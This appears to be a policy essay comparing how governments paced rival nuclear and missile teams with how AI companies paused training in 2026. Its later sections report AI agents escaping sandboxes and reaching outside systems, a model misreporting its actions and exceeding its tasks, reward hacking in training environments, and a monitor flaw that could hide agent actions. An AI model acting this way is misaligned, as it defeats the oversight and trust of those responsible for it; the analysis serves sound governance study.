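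Congress set tight limits on the contest, which were much better for safety than a simple race for explosive power would have been. The new warhead could have no more explosive power than the old one and had to suit the same kinds of targets. The designers had to make it safer, more secure and easier to manufacture, and the government had to be able to certify it without a nuclear test.

The scientists were delighted. Each laboratory had about 20 people on its core team and a few hundred others working part-time, and each submitted a proposal of more than 1,000 pages in March 2006. Joseph Martz, who led the Los Alamos team, said his staff worked nights and weekends and he had to tell them to go home. Goodwin's team at Livermore ran simulations around the clock. These hours show how quickly the old competitive spirit returned after thirteen years without nuclear tests, though they do not prove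 that anyone skipped a check.

Critics feared that the contest would eventually weaken the test ban. The physicist Sidney Drell, an adviser to the Energy Department, did not believe that any general or president would rely on a new, untested design for long. If he was right, the laboratories could follow all the rules of the contest and still create pressure for another nuclear test. But the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) thought modern designs would be more reliable than the old ones.

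The government chose Livermore's design in March 2007. Congress, which had started the race, then stopped it by giving the program no money for the 2008 budget year, and the warhead never went into production. The program was easier to cancel than one with thousands of production workers, because its 2006 budget had been only $25 million and the expensive factories did not yet exist.

The laboratories had nothing new to compete for, although stewardship and their maintenance work continued and the government kept both design teams. The test ban also remained in force, so Congress had cancelled the weapon without having to decide whether to trust the designers to build it without testing it.

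### What the National Academies found in 2015

Congress ordered the National Academies' study (Physics Today, 2015). The committee found that peer review between the laboratories, in which experts examine each other's work, was "healthy and robust", but that design competition was "not robust".

The National Academies found that laboratory managers valued peer review and that scientists had good reasons to want it. A second opinion could save them from an embarrassing mistake, and preparing for the review often led designers to find errors themselves. The committee looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear examples. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because without explosive tests some missed problems might never be discovered.

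The contest to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead was a partial exception to this good record. It motivated designers and produced original ideas, but the laboratories' experts had no proper chance to criticise each other's designs before the final presentations to officials. The study found "deep resentments" at the laboratories, and mistrust of the NNSA that had lasted until 2015. It recommended that the NNSA publish the selection criteria before any future contest. It also recommended letting the rivals review each other's work and answer criticism before officials saw the results.

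An AI authority could copy this procedure by having two teams examine each other's safety evidence before either could present a finished model to the head of the program. Reviewers would still have a reason to exaggerate faults if their own team stood to win the next project, so the procedure would work better in a program where teams don't compete for projects.

The committee worried most that the laboratories had stopped exercising the full range of skills needed to design a weapon. There had been studies since 1992, but no competition in which teams took a new nuclear explosive from an idea to a working prototype. The number of staff with hands-on experience of design or testing was falling, and the committee expected it to reach zero in the next decade or so. The committee recommended a series of new competitions in which the laboratories would build prototypes and test them without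 a nuclear explosion, and none of the prototypes would enter the stockpile.

The end of testing had slowed the creation of new weapons, and the experts saw the consequences as a danger to national security. Ten years later, Scheber (2025) still wanted more experiments so that inexperienced designers could "push the limits of design". During a long pause in AI development, researchers would probably give a similar warning that the program was losing skills it might need against a foreign rival, and they could be right.

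### Obedience without a change of heart

An authority that controls a chokepoint, such as the only test site, can stop explosions without changing what the designers want, even if all of them want more tests. The designers' wishes matter when the authority relaxes the rule or when the designers find useful work that the rule does not cover.

The United States government has a good record of stopping work at its two nuclear weapons laboratories. Both stopped explosive testing when the government told them to, and Congress ended the replacement warhead program by cutting its funding. The Atomic Energy Commission had earlier been much less successful at preventing the rivalry from forming, because its commissioners faced pressure from the Air Force, Congress and Edward Teller.

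The laboratories' aims changed only partly. Their scientists came to value peer review, and by 2023 they were cooperating on the W87-1, a warhead based on earlier designs but with every part newly made. Livermore was designing it, and Los Alamos was to supply the detonators and plutonium cores. But the enthusiasm in 2006 suggests that many designers still wanted to create something new and to beat the other laboratory.

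Keeping both laboratories ready was expensive. The Washington Monthly mentions federal money for "make-work" meant only to keep weapons scientists busy. It also reports that some members of an official task force privately wanted to merge the two design laboratories, which would almost certainly have meant closing Livermore. Los Alamos Study Group (2014), a critic of the laboratories, blamed excessive duplication between them for "entrepreneurial mission inflation". The government kept both, partly because it valued the independent checks each provided on the other.

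The United States could safely be generous with equipment, because a faster supercomputer did not let a laboratory get around the ban on explosions. An AI authority could not safely compensate its teams for waiting in the same way, because the reward AI researchers would most want is more compute, which they could use to train the next model.

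## Did governments control the rival missile builders they paid for?

During the Cold War, the Soviet and American governments paid rival teams to build missiles. Missile development had no chokepoint as effective as the nuclear test, so a government that wanted fewer missiles, or fewer kinds of them, had to decide which teams would lose. The head of a merged AI program would face the same decision whenever two teams wanted to build the next system.

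Soviet leaders had more formal power over their missile builders than an American defence secretary had. The Soviet state owned every laboratory and factory, and its leaders had no shareholders or independent legislature to satisfy. The defence secretary had to work with private contractors, proud military services and Congress.

### Soviet designers and their patrons

A Soviet design bureau was a state organisation that designed weapons and tested prototypes. Separate factories then mass-produced the weapons. The engineer in charge of a bureau, the chief designer, needed the state's approval for each new project. He could seek support from the ministries that ran the factories, the armed forces that would use the weapon, or the Communist Party's Central Committee, which had its own department for the defence industry. The party leader ranked above them all.

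The most famous chief designer was Sergei Korolev, whose R-7 rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. According to Astronautix, a space history site, Korolev won approval for the R-7 in 1953, and a new bureau under his assistant, Mikhail Yangel, took over his shorter-range missiles so that Korolev could concentrate on the R-7. Like Livermore, Yangel's bureau was set up to divide the work and later became a competitor.

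A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, employed the son of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was Chelomei's most important patron. In September 1964, a few weeks before he fell from power, Khrushchev watched Chelomei's UR-200 missile and Yangel's competing R-36 at the Baikonur launch site. He then cancelled the UR-200. RussianSpaceWeb notes that Khrushchev's son was still wondering why in memoirs published in 2000. The decision shows that a Soviet leader could choose between rival missiles, even at the expense of a designer he favoured.

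### A divided race to the Moon

The Soviet Moon program shows how much the designers depended on their patrons. Chelomei had the job of sending cosmonauts around the Moon, while Korolev's bureau worked on landing there. After Khrushchev's fall, Korolev lobbied the new leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitri Ustinov, the senior official in charge of space, to give him Chelomei's project. He succeeded in late 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*.

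Officials could see that the work overlapped. In 1965 Leonid Smirnov, who ran the government's Military-Industrial Commission, ordered Korolev and Chelomei to find a way to combine their two spacecraft. According to NASA's history *Challenge to Apollo*, the immediate result was that the responsible minister set up "yet another" commission to examine both bureaus.

The rivalry continued after Korolev's death. In November 1967 the government approved further work on Chelomei's proposed Moon rocket, the UR-700, although his rivals were already building another, the N-1. According to RussianSpaceWeb, people at the time expected the UR-700 to take another six or seven years, and Chelomei had little hope of beating the Americans. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, nevertheless test-fired engines for it until July 1969. That month an N-1 fell back onto its launch pad and exploded,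 and American astronauts landed on the Moon.

A NASA article (2013) describes the Soviet lunar program as several efforts, "all viciously competing for funds and patronage", and adds that Korolev's early successes never gave him much authority over his competitors. Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other* that journalists, historians and former participants have repeatedly claimed that a quarrel between Korolev and Glushko doomed the N-1 from the start. But he also mentions managerial gridlock, shortages and the limits of Soviet technology, any of which could have delayed even a united program.

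*The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* argues that a handful of party leaders, rather than the chief designers, effectively controlled crewed spaceflight throughout the 1960s, and that the designers had less and less influence on policy after 1960. The two accounts are compatible, because party leaders could take a project from one designer and give it to another, as they did in 1965, but they kept too many projects going.

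Rivalry under the Soviet government probably slowed its Moon programme. By the time Korolev died, NASA's centres and contractors were all working to a single written plan for reaching the Moon. But NASA also had more money, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from having a single plan.

### How both sides won in 1969

The best evidence on Soviet missile decisions comes from interviews. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) questioned former Soviet officers, officials and weapons specialists about the Cold War for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study by the contractor BDM for the Pentagon. Hines, who led the work, used the same interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995).

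Several of the witnesses described a dispute over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can hit targets on another continent. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted a new ICBM to match the latest version of the American Minuteman. Ustinov and Smirnov asked Chelomei and Yangel for designs, and both designs were ready for production by mid-1969.

In July, Brezhnev chaired a meeting of 50 to 60 ministers, generals, designers and scientists near Yalta. They were supposed to agree on guidelines for the next 15 years of weapons purchases, because purchasing had slipped out of central control. But the meeting turned into a contest between Chelomei's missile, which carried six warheads, and Yangel's, which carried four but had better protection against a nuclear attack.

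The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, supported Chelomei, as did the minister whose factories would build the missile. Ustinov supported Yangel, and so did Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences. Keldysh said the dispute was really about strategy. A poorly protected missile is most useful to a country that intends to fire first, while a well-protected one can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. He thought only the ability to retaliate would deter the Americans.

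Brezhnev called a 20-minute break and complained to Grechko and Ustinov that they should have settled the question before the meeting. He then had Ustinov, Keldysh and two others rework the decision, and they recommended producing both missiles, which became known in the West as the SS-17 and SS-19. Grechko still tried to delay the paperwork. When an official brought the documents to his country house for a signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for hours.

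The Soviet government also paid for a third missile, Yangel's heavy R-36M. Chelomei hoped his cheaper design would replace it too. According to Missilery.info's *UR-100N UTTH strategic missile system with 15A35 missile*, the leadership considered heavy missiles essential and kept the R-36M.

The theory of bureaucratic politics predicts this kind of compromise. Brezhnev had the authority to reject either missile, but both had powerful supporters whom he did not want to upset. The final decision did include one real choice, which was to adopt Keldysh's principle that missiles should be able to survive an attack. Grechko then used his position to delay the stronger silos and mobile launchers that the principle required.

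The fullest account of the meeting comes from Igor Illarionov, who took notes there and thought the compromise was very harmful to the economy. He was also Ustinov's aide, so he had reason to present Grechko's side as foolish. The outcome is much more certain than the details, because the Soviet Union deployed both missiles.

### Did industry build weapons the armed forces did not want?

Many of the officials Hines interviewed said the defence industry decided what the armed forces got. One told a story about the director of a large missile factory who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. When Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, the director asked how else he would feed his workers. Ustinov took the missiles.

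Nikolai Kravets, a general in the missile forces, said that the Soviet Union had up to 12 types of ICBM in service at once, because competing designs usually all went into production. The United States had three in the mid-1970s. Another specialist, Aleksei Kalashnikov, repeatedly proposed cutting the number of Soviet types to two or three, but Ustinov was worried about unemployment. Hines also cites a military analyst who wrote in 1991 that the country had stored ten times as many missiles as its forces on alert required.

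Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department, called the process an internal arms race, but most of what he and the others described was overproduction rather than bureaus hurrying to beat one another. If both designs were likely to go into production, a designer lost little by finishing second. The factories wanted steady work, like the contractors in Kurth's account of American aerospace. Hines found that the factories often resisted new technology because it interrupted production, and they kept making obsolete missiles.

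Some of the weapons that the armed forces had not asked for may even have made war less likely. Grechko opposed mobile ICBMs, but a mobile missile is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so its owner has less reason to fire first.

Control over funding also shifted towards the producers. Until 1976, a department of the General Staff, the military's central planning body, recommended how much each service should receive and placed orders for weapons. Ustinov became defence minister that year and took the department away from the General Staff. After that, the Military-Industrial Commission received funds directly, and the services had to appeal to it or to Ustinov's ministry. General Makhmut Gareev recalled that the officers realised they had been "taken over by the enemy".

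Gareev's bitterness is also a reason for caution. The General Staff lost many of these arguments, and its retired officers could blame industry for a ruinous military build-up they had taken part in. But Kataev made similar complaints, and his are harder to dismiss because he had worked for the department that promoted industry's interests.

Hines tried to reduce the usual problems with interviews by asking people the same questions wherever possible, keeping their answers separate and going back to nearly all of them. But he could not get useful documents from the Soviet archives for the period after 1960, so he had few records to check the answers against. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that even Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely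 persuaded by its findings on the defence industry.

The interviews also suggest that the build-up was driven by fear. Soviet leaders thought the United States was seeking a lead and might strike first, so they wanted more ICBMs as protection. Almost all the witnesses said the Soviet Union developed new technology mainly in response to American advances. Fear of the United States probably explains why the Soviet Union wanted so many missiles, while the power of industry helps explain why it built so many kinds and kept so many spares.

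### Thor and Jupiter

The United States also developed duplicate missiles. In 1955 the Army proposed an intermediate-range missile called Jupiter, the Air Force proposed one called Thor, and the Defense Department approved both. Each was meant to fly about 1,500 miles, far enough to reach the Soviet Union from allied countries. The Army could cite vague agreements from 1950 and 1954 about which service was responsible for missiles, which it interpreted in its own favor.

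There was a case for having two teams, because nobody yet knew how to build such a missile. *The Great Missile Hoax*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, accepted that the original decision might have been logical but argued that it had become wasteful and that the government should drop one approach. The magazine belonged to the Air Force's supporters, so it naturally wanted to drop Jupiter.

In November 1956 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, tried to settle the matter by dividing the work among the services. The Air Force gained control over both missiles, according to 2020 reading notes on Michael Armacost's *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy*. The Army was left developing Jupiter, which it would not be allowed to use. The Navy, which had been the Army's partner on Jupiter, left to develop its submarine missile, Polaris.

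But Wilson had decided only who would operate the missiles. He had cancelled neither, and the Army still had its engineers and its project. According to a once top-secret record posted online by ICAAD, a human rights group, Wilson complained to President Eisenhower that the country had a "mess" of Jupiter and Thor missiles. Eisenhower answered that they would not be a mess if they worked.

In 1957 Wilson ordered the Air Force to cut production of Thor test missiles from four a month to two. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Time's *Defense Retreat from Pessimism* reported that the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, reversed Wilson's order and left open the possibility of producing Jupiter as well. The government soon approved both missiles. The Air Force supplied 60 Thors to Britain and deployed 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. It had withdrawn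 them all by the end of 1963 because longer-range missiles were taking over their role.

Rivalry may have helped the two teams move quickly. The Air Force first tried to launch a Thor in January 1957, about 13 months after choosing a manufacturer. But both services also feared falling behind the Soviet Union, and there was no team without a competitor to compare them with. The extra cost is easier to see, since the government paid for two sets of factories, training and support equipment for missiles that did the same job and stayed in service for only a few years.

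The head of a merged AI program could easily repeat Wilson's mistake. If she gave one team the exclusive right to release models but let another continue its research, the second team would keep its staff and wait for an opportunity, such as a sudden advance in China.

### McNamara's budget

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, had a better way of choosing between weapons. Previously, each service had decided how to spend most of its own share of the budget. McNamara's staff grouped weapons by purpose, so they could compare the Air Force's Minuteman missile with the Navy's Polaris and with bombers as ways of deterring a Soviet attack.

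The 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* shows why this was useful. It recommended buying 100 Minutemen in protected silos for $461 million and 50 mobile, train-carried ones for $935 million. Each mobile missile cost about four times as much as one in a silo. The administration dropped the mobile version before the end of the year.

The memorandum also recommended 92 Skybolts, missiles that bombers would launch. McNamara changed his mind about those too, and in November 1962 he announced plans to cancel Skybolt after it failed its tests, even though Britain was relying on it for its own nuclear force. He had good alternatives, because Polaris and Minuteman were both working. According to *Robert McNamara as Secretary of Defense*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, he also cancelled a large new ICBM in 1967 on the grounds that it would be destabilising.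 But that missile had come out of a study of an Air Force proposal, and the same study led to more advanced missiles after he left office.

His best-known limit was on the Minuteman. PopMatters' *The Missile Next Door* describes how the Air Force was planning for thousands of missiles in 1960 and promoted them with advertisements, magazine stories and publicity tours. The general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles reportedly wanted 10,000 Minutemen, but the United States ended up with 1,000.

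McNamara could defend a limit on missiles because he had a standard for how many were enough. He called it "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. Once the United States could do that, additional missiles were worth much less.

The standard alone did not produce the figure of 1,000. In December 1963 the president's budget director, Kermit Gordon, reviewed the planned numbers in his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. He thought American forces with the 950 Minutemen already approved would virtually meet the standard, even on pessimistic assumptions. But he suggested only a slower build-up to the planned total of 1,200.

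| Minutemen deployed by the end of budget year | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 600 | 800 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Gordon's recommendation | 600 | 750 | 850 | 950 | 1,100 | 1,200 |

Another memorandum, in the National Security Archive's collection, gives a practical reason for planning on 1,200 missiles. Officials could review new intelligence the following year and decide again without interrupting installation. Even in McNamara's system, the construction schedule somewhat influenced the size of the force. He settled on 1,000 about a year later.

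### Did McNamara want fewer than 1,000?

Some evidence suggests that McNamara would have accepted a smaller force. The journalist David Halberstam later told a story in which Kennedy's advisers worked out that 450 missiles would do much the same job as 950. McNamara agreed but said 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". In his 1980 history of the decisions, the strategic analyst Desmond Ball also attributed the size of the force largely to political bargaining.

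McNamara gave a different explanation in a 1967 speech. He said the United States had built more missiles than it needed because it had not known how many the Soviet Union was planning. Both explanations could be true, because an official who is unsure of a foreign rival's plans will find it harder to refuse a military service that has support in Congress.

Halberstam's story is second-hand, and the plan for 1,200 shows that McNamara was once prepared to go above 1,000. It is safer to say that he held the total far below what the Air Force wanted than that 1,000 was his preferred number.

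McNamara's limit also restricted only the number of missiles the Air Force could have, not what each one could do. While the total stayed at 1,000, the government planned to spend $2.9 billion over five years on replacing the first Minutemen with better ones. Of the replacements, 550 were Minuteman IIIs, which could each carry three warheads and aim them at different targets. The other 450 carried one each, so the force eventually had 2,100 warheads.

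An AI authority could face the same difficulty if it limited how many frontier models its teams trained each year. The teams would want to make each one as large as possible.

### When the centre could choose

Khrushchev and McNamara both cancelled missiles that had influential supporters, while Brezhnev and Wilson each paid for two when one would have been enough. Formal power does not explain the difference, because Brezhnev had more authority over Soviet industry than McNamara had over American contractors. But Brezhnev disliked conflict, and by the mid-1970s he was too ill to lead.

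Independent advice also mattered. McNamara's analysts did not work for the services whose weapons they compared. The Soviet Central Committee relied on the Military-Industrial Commission for technical expertise, so the people who wanted to build a weapon also advised on whether the country needed it. Keldysh, a partial exception, persuaded Brezhnev to accept a new principle but could not make Grechko carry it out.

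McNamara also had less to fear from the losers. If he cancelled Skybolt, the Air Force still had Minuteman, and an American contractor could look for other work. A Soviet missile factory had no other customer, and Ustinov considered himself responsible for its workers. In a merged AI program, a losing team would accept the decision more easily if its researchers could move to worthwhile jobs elsewhere in the program.

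Even a firm decision might not last. Hodgson's study of disputes between the armed services and their civilian leaders includes the B-1 bomber, which one president cancelled and the next revived. He treats Congress as an important participant in each case. Teams that can appeal to a legislature, or wait for a new leader, have a reason to keep their plans ready.

The missile programs offer little evidence that rivalry under one government always speeds up work. Illarionov remembered one early Soviet project with no internal competitor as unusually quick. Around 1950, a special directorate assigned a single bureau to design an air defence system for Moscow. The directorate could use any factory and any funds, and nobody debated its decisions. When the government broke up the directorate and moved the work to ordinary ministries, officials had to fight over every small innovation, and progress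 slowed.

Rivalry more clearly affected the number, variety and cost of missiles. A government that approves two missiles can usually find the money for both, but two AI teams may have to share a fixed supply of chips. In that case, a compromise like Brezhnev's would slow frontier AI development unless the authority bought enough extra compute for both teams.

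## What have AI companies shown about pacing their own teams?

AI companies already divide a limited supply of chips among teams that want more. Each company resembles a small merged program in which managers are the principal and research and product teams are the agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each told teams to stop some work after AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during training or testing.

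Most of these orders concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The tasks and the software around them are called environments. Many environments let the model run code or use other tools, so training in them can make it much more capable but also gives it opportunities to do things its developers never intended.

Most of the dates in the table come from the companies' own statements, mainly OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

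| Company | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments it used for training | About a month, from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, from late July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks in the summer, with some still paused on 31 August |
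| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved on 28 September |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart.

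The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its engineers used the time to better isolate the training systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring of what the models were doing.

OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, requires strong safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until those safeguards were ready and had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

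The rules gave OpenAI's managers a reason to slow down that they had accepted in advance, but the managers still made the decision. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The people who can pause a model are therefore also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security standard, but on 18 August many other Astra jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work ahead of other teams' work (alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend). It did not publish how many staff or chips it reassigned.

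The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, 39 days after it discovered the attack. When it announced the restart on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had built with more than 100,000 AI chips in its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

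The run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI did not need to end the pause to launch the released model. OpenAI says it had also delayed parts of the released model's development while it tested the safeguards. It does not say when it would otherwise have released the model, so the length of that delay is unknown.

### A wider stop in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It used the service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, which the company's network restrictions had left open. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and this time also stopped using them internally. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further simulated attacks on its own systems.

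OpenAI paused training of its frontier AI models for 11 days over security concerns. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted training on 1 October.

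These results suggest that the pause was useful, because the tests found serious problems that the company then repaired. They also show why a principal should be careful about ending a pause once the original fault has been fixed. OpenAI had spent much of the summer improving its defences, and an agent still got through within weeks. If the company had closed only that gap in September, it would have missed the others.

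On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

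This decision held back a product, which is different from slowing the research behind it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. Customers had to wait for a more capable Astra, but OpenAI still released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

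OpenAI has since made some of these controls permanent. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it says frontier models now train without live internet access and need a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says the new requirements slow its releases but does not say by how much, and it sets no limit on how fast its models' capabilities may grow.

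### What Anthropic froze and what it left running

Anthropic began its main reorganisation before any of that summer's public incidents. By spring 2026 its teams were building training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. Some environments rewarded models for cheating, and others set tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to please an imagined reviewer.

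In April Anthropic began a freeze of roughly a month on all changes to the training environments it was using. It rebuilt its review process and asked the teams that had made the environments to test and repair them. Reviewers flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use, and each one had to pass a new check before it could enter another training run. The freeze applied to changes to the environments, so model training may have continued.

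Anthropic reports that its security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from the main stages of model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

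A company that wants to slow down has to give its engineers something else to do, and Anthropic evidently did this on a fairly large scale. The engineers were probably easier to persuade because the assignment was temporary. The new work also made it safer for them to return to building powerful models, so they did not have to give up that aim.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. In July the company found that its models had reached real computer systems during tests run by an outside contractor, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, although some environments still needed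 human review or better monitoring software.

Anthropic does not say how much of its training took place in the paused environments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause delayed a new model. The company has continued to remove faulty environments. In a later account of the incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly the models might behave, and said it had added more checks. Its November decision to delay a whole model's main training went further.

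### How much time did the pauses cost?

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted a total of about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Even if all capability research had stopped on those days, the delay would have been far shorter than the roughly four years that Gan's common rule adds. In fact, OpenAI stresses that the summer pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI may also have recovered some of the lost time, because researchers who cannot start a large run can still prepare data, write code and plan experiments, and then make faster progress when the chips are available again. The company says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a figure for either. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small amount for a company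 that trains models on 100,000 chips.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was planning for much larger models. *Pacing our model development*, the newsletter that explained its approach to pacing, also announced that the company had joined a data centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. Pausing a training run is consistent with building a data centre, since the company could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But a brief pause has little lasting effect on a company's speed if its supply of compute keeps growing.

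Competition gave both companies a reason to keep the pauses short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that both were preparing to go public and their different approaches to safety could put their next models on different schedules. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5.

A merged program would remove this particular pressure, since OpenAI and Anthropic could not take each other's customers during a pause.

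But some of the outside pressure favoured caution. By the end of September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI also had to reassure customers and future shareholders that it could control its systems, so it is hard to know whether its managers would have paused for so long if only their own staff had known about the incidents. A secret government program would have fewer critics, and its managers might find it easier not to pause.

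### What outsiders could see

The pauses show that managers can stop AI training quickly, at least when the work runs on chips they control. A training run needs a lot of compute for weeks or months, so a team that loses its chips cannot continue in secret. Control of the chips gave the companies a chokepoint almost as effective as the nuclear test site.

OpenAI needed much more detailed knowledge to decide which jobs could restart. It reviewed them individually, which gave each team a chance to argue that its own work was safe or urgent. The company has not described any such arguments, or said which teams, if any, asked for exemptions, who refused them, or whether anyone wanted a longer pause. Its account of an orderly shutdown may therefore leave out a great deal of bargaining.

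Anthropic gives one small example of what can go wrong at this stage. Its automatic monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers dismissed them. The reviewers may have been careless, overworked or under pressure from the teams that built the environments, and each cause would need a different remedy.

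The timing of announcements also misled outsiders. On 19 August, Axios contrasted OpenAI, which had just announced its pause, with Anthropic, which had said its most capable models did not need one if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. The companies' conduct was more alike than it had looked, although they had taken different positions on whether to stop a whole model.

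In September, the public learned of OpenAI's pause five days after it began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A competitor relying on these announcements could not have matched the pause day for day. A government that owned the companies could demand the information at once, but it would still depend on their engineers to explain it.

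Outside experts have begun to see more. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its products' safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

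The review was useful, but it examined the monitoring software. Two outside reviewers who can read the code may find that a monitor misses something but not learn that a manager overruled the person who wanted to fix it.

### Google merged two laboratories to go faster

The closest corporate example of a merger is Google DeepMind. Google had owned DeepMind, a London laboratory, since 2014, and also had a large research group in California, Google Brain. Each developed its own language models, so Google was paying for two separate efforts at the frontier.

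In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined its Google Brain and DeepMind teams under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that putting the researchers in one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". He also said the new unit would build more capable systems more safely and responsibly. Its first big project was the Gemini family of models, which Google announced that December.

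Google therefore merged Brain and DeepMind to move faster, which is almost the opposite of pacing. It already had the authority to order both laboratories to slow down, but competition from outside the company made it want to speed up. Pooling researchers and chips was a sensible way to do that, as the earlier calculation based on Gan's equations suggests. We cannot know how quickly the two laboratories would have produced a model like Gemini separately, so the merger's effect on speed is uncertain.

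Merging the laboratories gave the researchers a common employer, but that employer still pressed them to move quickly. In February 2025 The New York Times reported on a memo to the Gemini staff from Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, who recommended working 60 hours a week and told them that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot".

### Disputes over chips and direction

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's process for allocating compute in 2025 as "pain and suffering", because so many good projects need the same chips. Senior executives divide compute between research and products, and the heads of research then divide their share among the research teams.

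Competition with other companies can change these priorities very quickly. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new version of Gemini, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and several new products. The pauses of 2026 relied on the same power to redirect staff, this time towards security.

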